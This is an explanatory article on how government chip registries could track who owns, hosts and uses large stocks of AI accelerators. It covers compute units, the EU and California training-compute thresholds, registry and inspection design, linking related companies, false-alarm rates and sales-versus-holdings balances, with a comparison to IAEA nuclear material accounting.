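# Using chip registries to find unnoticed holders of large AI compute, and what ownership records miss

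## Why regulators want to know who holds AI chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best known. A chip registry is an official record of who holds these chips and of each transfer between holders. Regulators want one mainly because the United States restricts where the most powerful chips may go, and because the European Union and California now place legal duties on developers of the largest AI models, which take many chips to build.

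Developers need so many chips because of how AI models work. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, is essentially a very large set of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using large amounts of data. An AI chip can do many of these calculations at once, but a single chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them.

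Developers also keep wanting more compute (computing power), because models improve fairly predictably as the compute used in training grows. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The compute a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so developers spent more and built bigger clusters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported 25,000 of a newer type, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS. The explainer also mentions a planned OpenAI machine with 400,000 chips of an even later generation. Serving a finished model to the public takes chips too. One copy may run on a few dozen, but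 a popular service needs thousands.

Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a published algorithm can easily copy it again, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip can be in only one place, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, of a kind Amazon had announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that large needs permits and a grid connection.

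An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though no AI supercomputer was known to be concealed this way. Finding the building does not reveal which models run inside it. Some specialised models with dangerous uses may also need so little compute that counting chips would never detect them.

### From designer to data centre

The early stages of the AI chip supply chain depend on very few companies. The designer is usually Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei. Most designers outsource manufacturing, and TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly every leading AI chip. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes this supply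 chain in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

After fabrication, workers and machines cut the wafer into individual chips, test them, and package the good ones with their memory. TSMC does this itself for Nvidia's H100, while other chips go to specialist packaging firms. The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, several boards go into a server, and the servers go into racks. Server makers sell some machines directly to the companies that will run them and others through distributors, who resell to smaller buyers. The chips then go into use in data centres.

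By the end of 2025, the five designers named above had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. About half were Nvidia's, and those supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk counted fewer than two dozen plants able to produce advanced AI chips, and noted that manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. The small number of firms and the existing serial numbers make this part of the supply chain attractive to anyone designing a registry. Huawei is the main exception. US export controls cut it off from TSMC, and its Ascend chips, about 6% of the 2025 total, are made in a separate supply chain that American and Taiwanese records would not capture.

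Chip vendors' sales figures are better evidence of how many chips exist than of where they ended up. Vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, and as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, that customer may be a server assembler rather than the company that will operate the hardware. Installation can then take weeks or months more. Outsiders are also uncertain about the totals because the companies do not consistently publish them. In Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

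Smugglers divert some chips between the vendor and the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, despite US controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

### Two units of compute

Regulators can't measure computing power just by counting chips, because chips differ so much in speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer models were faster. A reporting threshold set at a fixed number of chips would therefore represent a different amount of computing power every year.

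The most common remedy is to count chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in that quarter came to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

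US export law has its own unit, total processing performance or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency (BIS for short) that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second. Manufacturers conventionally count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the datasheet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives that speed for the H100 as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. One H100-equivalent is therefore a TPP of about 15,800, and by the same conversion a seventh-generation TPU has a TPP of roughly 36,000.

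The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The threshold is 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their silicon area. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for exports to China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit.

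The two units agree for most purposes, because halving the length of the numbers a chip works on usually about doubles its speed, so bit length times speed stays about the same. They differ for some recent designs because BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. Nvidia's B300 runs three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, according to IFP's think-tank analysis *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), so its TPP is 50% higher than its 8-bit speed would suggest. A registry would have to state which unit it uses.

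Neither unit accounts for memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it runs trained models faster. Yet its published TPP is also 15,832, according to Bernstein Research figures quoted by the South China Morning Post. Leaving out memory matters more as the hardware changes. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents remain a reasonable way to rank holders by size, but two holders with the same total may be able to do different things with it.

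### What the law attaches to compute

Export controls apply to chips, while the newer AI laws base their duties on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish certain information about the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest must also publish a safety framework.

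A thousand H100s running without a break at their full 8-bit datasheet speed would take about 58 days to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, and at 40% of it the job would take nearly five months. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 in the same time would take ten thousand chips. An organisation therefore needs access to at least some thousands of H100-equivalents to cross either threshold in a reasonable time, and leading developers are far past that. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the European threshold.

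Both laws rely on developers to come forward. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a model's provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, but it must first know that the model exists. In California, a company works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. This is probably good enough for well-known developers with products on sale, since journalists, customers and rivals watch them. It works badly for a company that has miscounted, has never heard of the rule, or does not want to be found. Training runs leave no public record of how many operations they took, and outsiders may not know that a model exists if it is used only inside the company.

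Developers have to get their AI chips from somewhere, so a regulator with a chip registry could list everyone who holds enough chips to matter and compare that list with the developers who have already declared themselves. It could then phone the holders who haven't. A call is enough because many large holders have ordinary reasons to own AI chips. Meta and Google, for example, use many of theirs to choose which ads and posts people see.

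### Owner, host and user

"Holding" a chip can mean owning, hosting or using it, and a different company often does each. The host runs the data centre where the chip is installed, and the user is the organisation whose computations run on it.

Start Campus runs the data centre site at Sines in Portugal, while Epoch AI's table of large data centres lists Nscale, a firm that rents out computing power, as the owner and Microsoft as the user. The same table lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, one of the largest AI data centres in the United States, and Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, as the user.

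The largest AI developers normally use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both owned very little of this hardware. They rented it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. A registry that recorded only owners would have listed almost no chips under the names of two of the developers that the European and Californian laws were written for.

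## What a chip registry records and how it is kept accurate

As far as outsiders can tell, no country runs a general registry of AI chips. Researchers have published most of the proposed designs since 2023, and their core is much the same. Every chip has an entry that lists its identifier, model, current holder, site and the date of the latest change. Each later event adds a line to the entry. Wherever possible, two parties report the event separately, so that a false or missing report creates a mismatch for the regulator to investigate.

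### Manufacture and identity

A registry has to start at the factory, before any sale, because some designers make AI chips largely for their own data centres. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a 2024 report by the research group Convergence Analysis, concluded that the US government could enforce a manufacturing registry by dealing with only two or three American vendors, since Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market. But the 95% figure leaves out chips that companies such as Google and Amazon keep for themselves.

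The designer reports each finished chip's identifier, model and speed. Packaging and testing firms also handle the chips, so the regulator can compare their counts with the designer's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds the factory's output logs and customs documents as further checks. Its plan separates a supply registry, where makers report what they produce and sell, from a chain of custody, which then tracks each chip's owner, location and declared use.

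Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone could secretly make "ghost chips" outside a chip registry, because advanced chip factories are so hard to build. A known factory might under-report its output, but inspectors could check for that by monitoring its machines with instruments or reviewing its orders for materials. Huawei is a harder case because its supply chain is separate and only the Chinese government could make it report.

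The serial numbers that chips already carry are good enough for bookkeeping, but they are weak proof that a holder still has a particular chip. A holder who had secretly sold a chip could put its number on a broken one and show that to an inspector. Storing a secret cryptographic key inside each chip would make this much harder. To check a chip, the registry sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its key. The registry then tests the signature with a matching public key that the maker filed at the start. A relabelled chip fails this test because it holds a different key.

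Sastry and colleagues mention another approach, the physically unclonable function, which identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. They do not settle how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early design for checking compliance with rules on AI training, warns that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections. Most such attacks damage the chip, though, and an inspector could probably see the damage.

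### Sale and resale

When Nvidia sells a chip, it reports the identifier, the buyer and the date to the registry, and the buyer confirms that the chip arrived. Without the confirmation, a seller could remove chips from its own record by naming a customer who never received them. Nvidia therefore stays the registered holder until the two reports match. The registered holder may then change to a server maker and later to a distributor before anyone switches the chip on.

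The data centre then reports where the chip is. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a non-profit's submission to BIS, recommended separate reports from chipmakers on large sales, from US buyers with large clusters, and from data centres on the models and numbers of chips they house. The reports can be used to check one another only when different companies file them. A large cloud company both buys chips and runs the data centre, so the chipmaker's report may be the only outside evidence of its holdings.

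A registry is most likely to become inaccurate when chips are resold. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Fist and Grunewald for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported chips and require owners to report when they resell, destroy or lose one. But the seller of a used chip may be a small firm that the regulator has never dealt with, and if neither party reports the sale, the registry will still list the old holder.

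The old holder has a reason to report a sale, since it will otherwise have to answer for a chip it no longer has. The buyer has less reason, especially if it wants to stay unnoticed. A refundable deposit might encourage buyers to register. The maker would pay a few per cent of the chip's price into a fund, which would repay the money over several years to whoever was the registered holder. A buyer who stayed off the register would lose the refund. This would probably prevent many careless omissions, but a buyer determined to hide would accept the loss.

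Resales abroad also raise a legal problem. American law already requires US organisations to report transfers of some military technology, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring reports of sales between two foreign organisations. The US government could try to require them by widening the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to future chips. Convergence Analysis expected allies to resist this as an overreach of American power and surveillance.

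There are less confrontational ways to do it. CNAS suggested that exporters' contracts require customers to get a BIS licence before reselling. A contract binds only the company that signed it, so each reseller would have to impose the same condition on the next buyer. CNAS also wanted the US government to help countries such as India, Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates run their own checks on buyers. National registries that shared data would avoid the dispute over jurisdiction, but only among governments willing to keep them.

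### Repair and retirement

Repairs could easily generate more reports than resales do. CNAS estimated that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year under heavy use. This is a rough estimate, which multiplies the manufacturer's failure rate by about five because chips in an older supercomputer failed about five times as fast as the manufacturer's figure. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would replace about 5,000 a year. For each swap, the operator reports the identifiers of the chip removed and the chip installed, and the repair firm confirms that it received the faulty one.

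An operator could also report a working chip as broken and sell it secretly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The treaty tries to prevent such sales by counting a broken chip as working until officials have overseen its destruction and filed a certificate. It also bans salvaging parts without permission. No official observes a loss or theft in this way, so a regulator would need to investigate whenever a holder reported large numbers of lost or stolen chips.

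The draft treaty is also stricter about moving chips. Its members must announce each planned transfer at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval, while most other proposals require only a report. Prior approval makes sense for countries that suspect each other of secret projects, but it would be a heavy burden on ordinary commerce. If it applied to every repair, data centres could have to wait two weeks for spare parts.

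### Confidentiality

Companies would have reason to worry about who sees the registry's data. The number of chips a company holds and the dates when more arrive would reveal to competitors how much it is investing and perhaps when it will train its next model. Sastry and colleagues raise this concern about a related proposal, compulsory reports on how much compute developers use in training. They expect such a database to attract commercial and government spies. Officials who left the regulator for a competing firm could take valuable knowledge with them.

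A list of chips is less revealing than that, because it needs no information about models, data or code. It would still show thieves and saboteurs where the chips are. A regulator could reduce the danger by exempting small holders and storing site addresses separately from company names.

It could also publish part of the registry, which would leave less to protect. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors, and many of the largest AI data centres are already publicly known. Publication would be harder to justify for military sites, or for a start-up whose stock of chips reveals its plans. But confidentiality alone doesn't seem enough reason not to have a registry. Governments already hold sensitive commercial records. For example, Sastry and colleagues point out that US businesses must report any cash payment above $10,000.

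### Inspections and their cost

Two companies that lie together can file matching reports, so inspectors also need to look at some of the chips. CNAS worked out how many. Suppose the registry lists S chips and N of them are no longer where they should be. A chip drawn at random then has a probability of N/S of being one of the missing ones. To have a probability p of drawing at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check n chips, where

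n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of the million chips on a list are missing, inspectors need to check 229 chips chosen at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. A longer list requires more inspections, because the same 10,000 chips are a smaller share of it. For the roughly 20 million chips shipped by the end of 2025, the same calculation gives about 9,200 inspections a year.

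Larger diversions are easier to catch. If 100,000 of the 20 million chips were missing, about 920 inspections a year would be enough. This is encouraging because estimates of smuggling have grown. In 2023, CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. In June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* judged that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine US controls.

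In the 2023 plan, BIS draws identifiers at random every two weeks, and the owners must mail those chips to a nearby US government office at short notice. Staff check the identifier, look for signs of tampering and return the chip within a day or two. *AI Chip Smuggling*, a 2026 analysis by the London institute BISI, reports that smugglers can pass an audit with non-working replica servers while the real ones go elsewhere, so reading the identifier is essential. Random draws can only find chips missing from known holders, because a chip that never entered the registry can't be drawn.

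Checking where chips are takes much less work than checking what they have done. Shavit proposed that inspectors confirm a chip's serial number, to show that the owner hasn't secretly resold it, and then examine logs of its computations. To have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10^25 operations among ten million advanced chips, they would need to inspect about 232,000 chips a year. That would take roughly 232 inspectors, nearly as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

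Cost looks like a weak objection to a chip registry. CNAS estimated that a pilot registry would cost under $1 million, and a full inspection programme about $11 million a year, mostly for staff. That $11 million was around 5% of BIS's 2023 budget, and would buy 275 chips at the paper's price of $40,000 each. It doesn't include what companies would spend on reporting, but many of them already track their hardware for maintenance and accounting.

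BIS may lack the capacity to enforce a registry. In 2021 it made only about 1,000 checks on the users of exported goods, across everything it controls, so even 460 chip inspections would have taken up nearly half its capacity. Convergence Analysis thought a president could order BIS to create a registry immediately, but that a "severely underfunded" agency might be unable to enforce it until Congress provided more money. CNAS had asked for an extra $57 million a year for BIS, mostly to modernise enforcement in general.

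### Chips already in use

A registry that listed only new chips would miss the millions already in data centres, so Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a one-off census. The paper mainly discusses a security processor that would sit beside each new AI chip and let the chip's owner prove how they were using it. Older chips lack this processor, so governments would want to know where they are and whether anyone is collecting them into large clusters.

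The census would begin with chipmakers' records and whatever lists governments already have. Scher and colleagues would add several years of sales records from distributors and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Officials could then compare the sales with what holders declare, but they would have to trace each batch of chips through the server maker and distributor to the company that installed it.

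Aarne and Petrie expect the census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips in large data centres and already keep records for export control. They accept that it would miss some chips. A government could hide its own data centre or press companies to falsify their records. The census would probably also miss smuggled chips, since the paper trail may end with a front company.

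The smallest holders would take longest to find. In Scher and colleagues' timetable, officials register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 take until the second year. Governments have only 120 days under the proposal's treaty text to find and register every cluster above 16, so on this timetable they would miss the deadline for the smallest clusters it covers.

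### Registering chips or clusters

Shavit and CNAS wanted a list of individual chips because inspectors need one to pick chips at random. A regulator who just wants to know who could train a powerful model might need only a list of clusters, which are groups of chips that work together. Each holder would report its site, the number and type of its chips and how they connect, and update the report every few months, so nobody would have to record each sale.

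President Biden took this approach in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order covered clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, were housed in one data centre and were networked at more than 100 gigabits a second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 of them would have reached the threshold. The definition did not specify a bit length, and on 8-bit numbers about half as many would have been enough.

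Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times lower than the order's. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The threshold also fits the draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, which 16 H100s would need about two years to reach. The Future of Life Institute accepted the order's threshold for its proposed registry but suggested that 10^19 operations a second might be better.

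The table shows how long a cluster at each threshold would take to reach the European and Californian limits on training compute. It assumes that every H100 runs continuously at its full 16-bit speed, so real training would be slower.

| Threshold | H100s | Time to 10^25 operations (EU) | Time to 10^26 operations (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | 20 years | 200 years |
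| Future of Life Institute, suggested alternative | 10,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Executive Order 14110 | 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

The order's threshold was too high for finding unnoticed holders. A company with 50,000 H100s in one building would have had nothing to report, although it could have passed California's limit in under a month. A threshold of sixteen is far lower than the existing laws require. Around 1,000 H100-equivalents would be low enough, since a cluster of that size would need months to reach even the European limit. Aarne and Petrie still favour a comparatively low threshold for chips in data centres. They argue that extra entries add little burden and that an existing record would make it much easier to extend oversight if smaller holdings turned out to be dangerous.

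Cluster registration relies on the holder to come forward, just as the AI laws rely on developers, and a holder can stay under the threshold by splitting its chips between sites. A chip registry handles both problems better because the chipmaker creates the entry whether or not the buyer wants one, and the regulator can add up all the chips a company holds, wherever they are.

The later proposals tend to combine the two. The Future of Life Institute proposed registering the individual chips in each large cluster. Scher and colleagues ask for serial numbers where they are available, and would track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared cluster. They would not register every chip outside a cluster, and ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. They expect few such chips to remain once officials have catalogued the clusters, and hope whistleblowers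 would report anyone who assembled a new cluster.

Very small purchases are probably not worth recording. CNAS would exempt sales of eight chips or fewer while such sales remain a small part of the market. Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer graphics cards, some of which are nearly as fast as data-centre chips. They would ask distributors for proof that a random sample of these cards went to ordinary customers.

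### The law in December 2026

Executive Order 14110 was the closest the United States came to a registry. Under it, BIS proposed in 2024 that American companies report quarterly if they were developing the most powerful models, planned to develop them, or had the hardware to do it. The last group would have included holders who had never trained a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule.

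Export-control records cover particular exports but don't give a running total of what each company holds. BIS requires reports after certain high-performance computers are delivered, and CNAS used this requirement as a model for its registry. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a November 2026 rule tightened controls on chip sales to third-party data centres abroad.

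Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). BISI says the act would also let the Commerce Secretary verify who owns exported chips. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. In mid-November, it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

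The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. The argument is mostly about location verification, a remote check on roughly where a chip is. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses this method in detail.

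The committee's version doesn't guarantee even a list of chips. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, but the department can choose from about four options, only one of which is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The requirement also applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so a company that bought 50,000 chips in Texas and installed them there would have no duty under the bill to tell anyone about them.

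## Searching the records for large holders nobody has noticed

Even if a country's registry covered chips at home as well as abroad, so that the company with 50,000 chips in Texas had an entry, officials would still have to notice that company among thousands of others. A large holder can go unnoticed because nobody has looked at its entry, which officials can fix by sorting holders by size. Its chips may also be listed under several company names, in which case officials have to work out which companies belong together. If its chips aren't in the registry at all, neither method helps, and officials have to compare the number of chips sold with the number that holders declare.

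Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend watching both chips and data centres. They expect chips to be the more reliable guide, partly because developers are getting better at distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model together. A search for large data centres would miss a developer who used five medium-sized ones.

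### From registry entries to groups of companies

The search starts with matching names, because one company may appear as Alder Compute Ltd in a sales report, ALDER COMPUTE LIMITED in a data centre's report and Alder Computing on a customs form. Software can remove differences in capitals, punctuation and legal endings, and a clerk can settle the doubtful cases. Company registration numbers are more dependable, since they usually stay the same when a company changes its name. Requiring one for every holder in the registry would remove most of this work.

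Officials then link companies that belong to the same group. These have different names and registration numbers, but their annual accounts often name a parent company. Where the accounts don't, officials can look for shared directors, addresses, phone numbers or bank accounts. Some parent companies hide the connection, which makes them much harder to find.

A shared detail is stronger evidence that two companies belong to the same group if unrelated companies rarely share it. Statisticians measure its strength with the ratio m/u, where m is the probability that two companies in the same group share the detail and u is the probability that two unrelated companies do.

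Suppose a registry has 10,000 holders, which makes about 50 million possible pairs of companies. If 5,000 of those pairs are related, the odds that a random pair is related are about 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that 40% of related pairs share a director, but only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs does. A shared director is then 4,000 times as common among related pairs, so finding one raises the odds to 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29%. Most pairs that share a director would still be unrelated. If the two companies also share an address, and this is 50 times as common among related pairs, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

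The calculation assumes that the two details are independent, and often they aren't. An agent who sets up companies may give hundreds of unrelated clients the same address and the same stand-in director. Software that linked all of them would report a large group that doesn't exist. Wrong links can also hide a real holder, because if the software links an unnoticed holder to Microsoft, officials will cross it off as part of a company they already know.

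The next step is to convert each company's chips to H100-equivalents and add them up by group. Epoch AI, for example, counts roughly 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each. It considers such conversions most accurate for training, so they are reasonably well suited to a search for possible developers of large models.

Officials flag every group above some threshold, and 5,000 H100-equivalents would be a plausible choice. Running at 40% of their full 8-bit speed, that many chips would take about a month to reach the European limit of 10^25 operations and nearly ten months to reach California's 10^26. Scher and Thiergart also use 5,000 chips as their example of a modest holding that could matter, because several such holdings could carry out a large training run together. They consider a government that secretly breaks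 a treaty, and suggest that inspectors might then have to watch even fairly small data centres. Under ordinary domestic law, officials can probably set a higher threshold for investigating holders than for registering them, because an investigation costs more than a database entry.

Finally, officials remove the groups they already know about, such as developers that have notified the European Commission or published a safety framework in California. They should compare sizes as well as names. If the registry now shows 60,000 H100-equivalents for a company they know as the owner of 6,000, they should contact it.

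Some holders will be easy to find this way, without any linking. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training AI at the end of September 2025, which is 24 times the threshold. Epoch AI believes they were mainly for self-driving cars. Tesla is well known, but an official who started with a list of AI companies might not think of a carmaker.

### Five companies with one parent

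The companies in this example are invented. Each holds 1,800 H100-equivalents, well below the threshold of 5,000.

| Registered holder | Chips | H100-equivalents | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Compute | 1,800 H100s | 1,800 | Accounts name Oakfield Holdings as parent |
| Birch Cloud | 1,800 H100s | 1,800 | Accounts name Oakfield Holdings as parent |
| Cedar Systems | 1,800 H100s | 1,800 | Same director and address as Alder |
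| Elm Analytics | 720 Blackwells | 1,800 | Same phone number and bank account as Birch |
| Hazel Data | 720 Blackwells | 1,800 | Accounts name Elm as parent |
| **Whole group** | **6,840 chips** | **9,000** | |

A company-by-company search flags nobody, but a search by group shows that Oakfield controls 9,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the threshold. At 40% of full speed, one of the five companies alone would need more than two years to reach 10^26 operations, while all five together would need a little over five months.

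The result depends on how much officials trust the weaker links. Hazel belongs to the group only through Elm, and Elm's only connection to Oakfield is a phone number and a bank account that it shares with Birch. Without Elm and Hazel, the group has 5,400 H100-equivalents, which is still enough to flag it. If the link to Cedar is also wrong, the total falls to 3,600 and Oakfield drops off the list. Officials could calculate two totals for every group, one with only the declared links and one that also includes the probable ones. When only the larger total passes the threshold, they could ask the companies who owns them before going any further.

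### False alarms

Unnoticed large holders are probably rare, so even an accurate search would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 holders in a registry are large and unknown to any regulator. A search that catches 90% of them finds 18. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980, because of bad links or out-of-date entries, it adds about 100 false alarms. Officials end up with about 118 names, of which only about 15% are unnoticed large holders.

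The general formula for the share of flags that are real is

share = cT / (cT + w(N − T))

where N is the number of holders, T the number of real targets, c the fraction of targets that the search catches and w the fraction of other holders that it wrongly flags. The value of w matters most here because it applies to nearly everyone in the registry. Raising c from 90% to 100% would add only two real names. Cutting w from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 90 false ones, and 64% of the remaining flags would be real.

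Whether 100 false alarms is too many depends on what officials do next. A small team could phone all 118 companies in a few weeks, and most calls would be short. Surprise inspections of them all would be slow and expensive, and would mainly affect companies that had done nothing wrong.

An official could shorten the list with a quick second check, such as reading each group's accounts and website before anyone contacts it. If this check keeps 90% of the real targets and 10% of the false alarms, about 16 real names and 10 false ones remain. But officials have now missed four of the 20 targets instead of two. The second check will also help less if it repeats the search's mistakes, for instance by relying on the same out-of-date company accounts.

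Officials can't measure the 90% directly, because they don't know which holders they missed. They could test the software on groups whose structure is already public, by deleting the parents' names from a copy of the data and counting how many groups the software puts back together. This will probably overestimate the share of hidden groups it would find, since groups that publish their structure are easier to link than groups that conceal it.

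### Chips that nobody has declared

No amount of linking will find a holder whose chips aren't in the records. Officials can still estimate how many chips are missing, by calculating the unaccounted-for balance:

balance = chips sold − chips held − chips retired

If makers have sold 1,000,000 chips, holders declare 930,000 and the registry records 20,000 as retired, then

1,000,000 − 930,000 − 20,000 = 50,000

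The 50,000 chips could belong to a single secret project or to thousands of small firms that forgot to report. Some of the chips may have broken without anyone telling the registry.

The figure for chips held has to come from new declarations by the holders or from inspections. The registry's transfer records can't supply it, because they list every chip under its last reported holder. Subtracting those entries from sales would leave a difference close to zero even if half the chips had disappeared.

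Small errors in the counts can change the balance a lot, because it is a small difference between large numbers. If makers actually sold 1,010,000 chips and the records are 1% too low, the true gap is 60,000. The same error could produce a balance of zero while someone held 10,000 undeclared chips, which would be twice the threshold if they were H100s.

The errors in different counts also combine. Suppose that sales and holdings each have a standard error of 1%, and that the two errors are independent. The standard error of the balance is then

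√(10,000² + 9,300²) ≈ 13,700 chips

Officials who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm would investigate only when the balance passed about 22,500 chips. A hidden stock of 10,000 would push it past that level less than one time in five. The stock would have to be about 45,000 for officials to have a 95% chance of noticing it.

Timing can cause much larger errors. By the end of 2025, vendors had sold AI chips with a total computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a typical chip took three months to go into operation, only about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at that date, and if it took six months, only about 12 million were. An analyst who subtracted running chips from sold chips would find 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents missing, all because of the delay. The analyst couldn't apply one fixed correction,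 because the delay changes over time. CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, but by the end of the year it needed only weeks.

A registry can avoid most of this problem, because a chip in a lorry or a warehouse still counts as held by its seller. Officials would need everyone to report for the same date, as companies do when they close their accounts.

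They could also calculate a separate balance for each chip model, distributor or country. A 1% error is 10,000 chips out of a million, but only 200 out of the 20,000 that passed through one distributor. Someone can then ask that distributor where the missing chips went. The calculation also works for a single holder. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

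### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses essentially the same sum to check whether governments have diverted plutonium or enriched uranium. It takes the opening stock at a plant, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with what is physically there at the end. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It divides nuclear sites into areas and balances each one separately, so that a loss in one place doesn't disappear in a national total.

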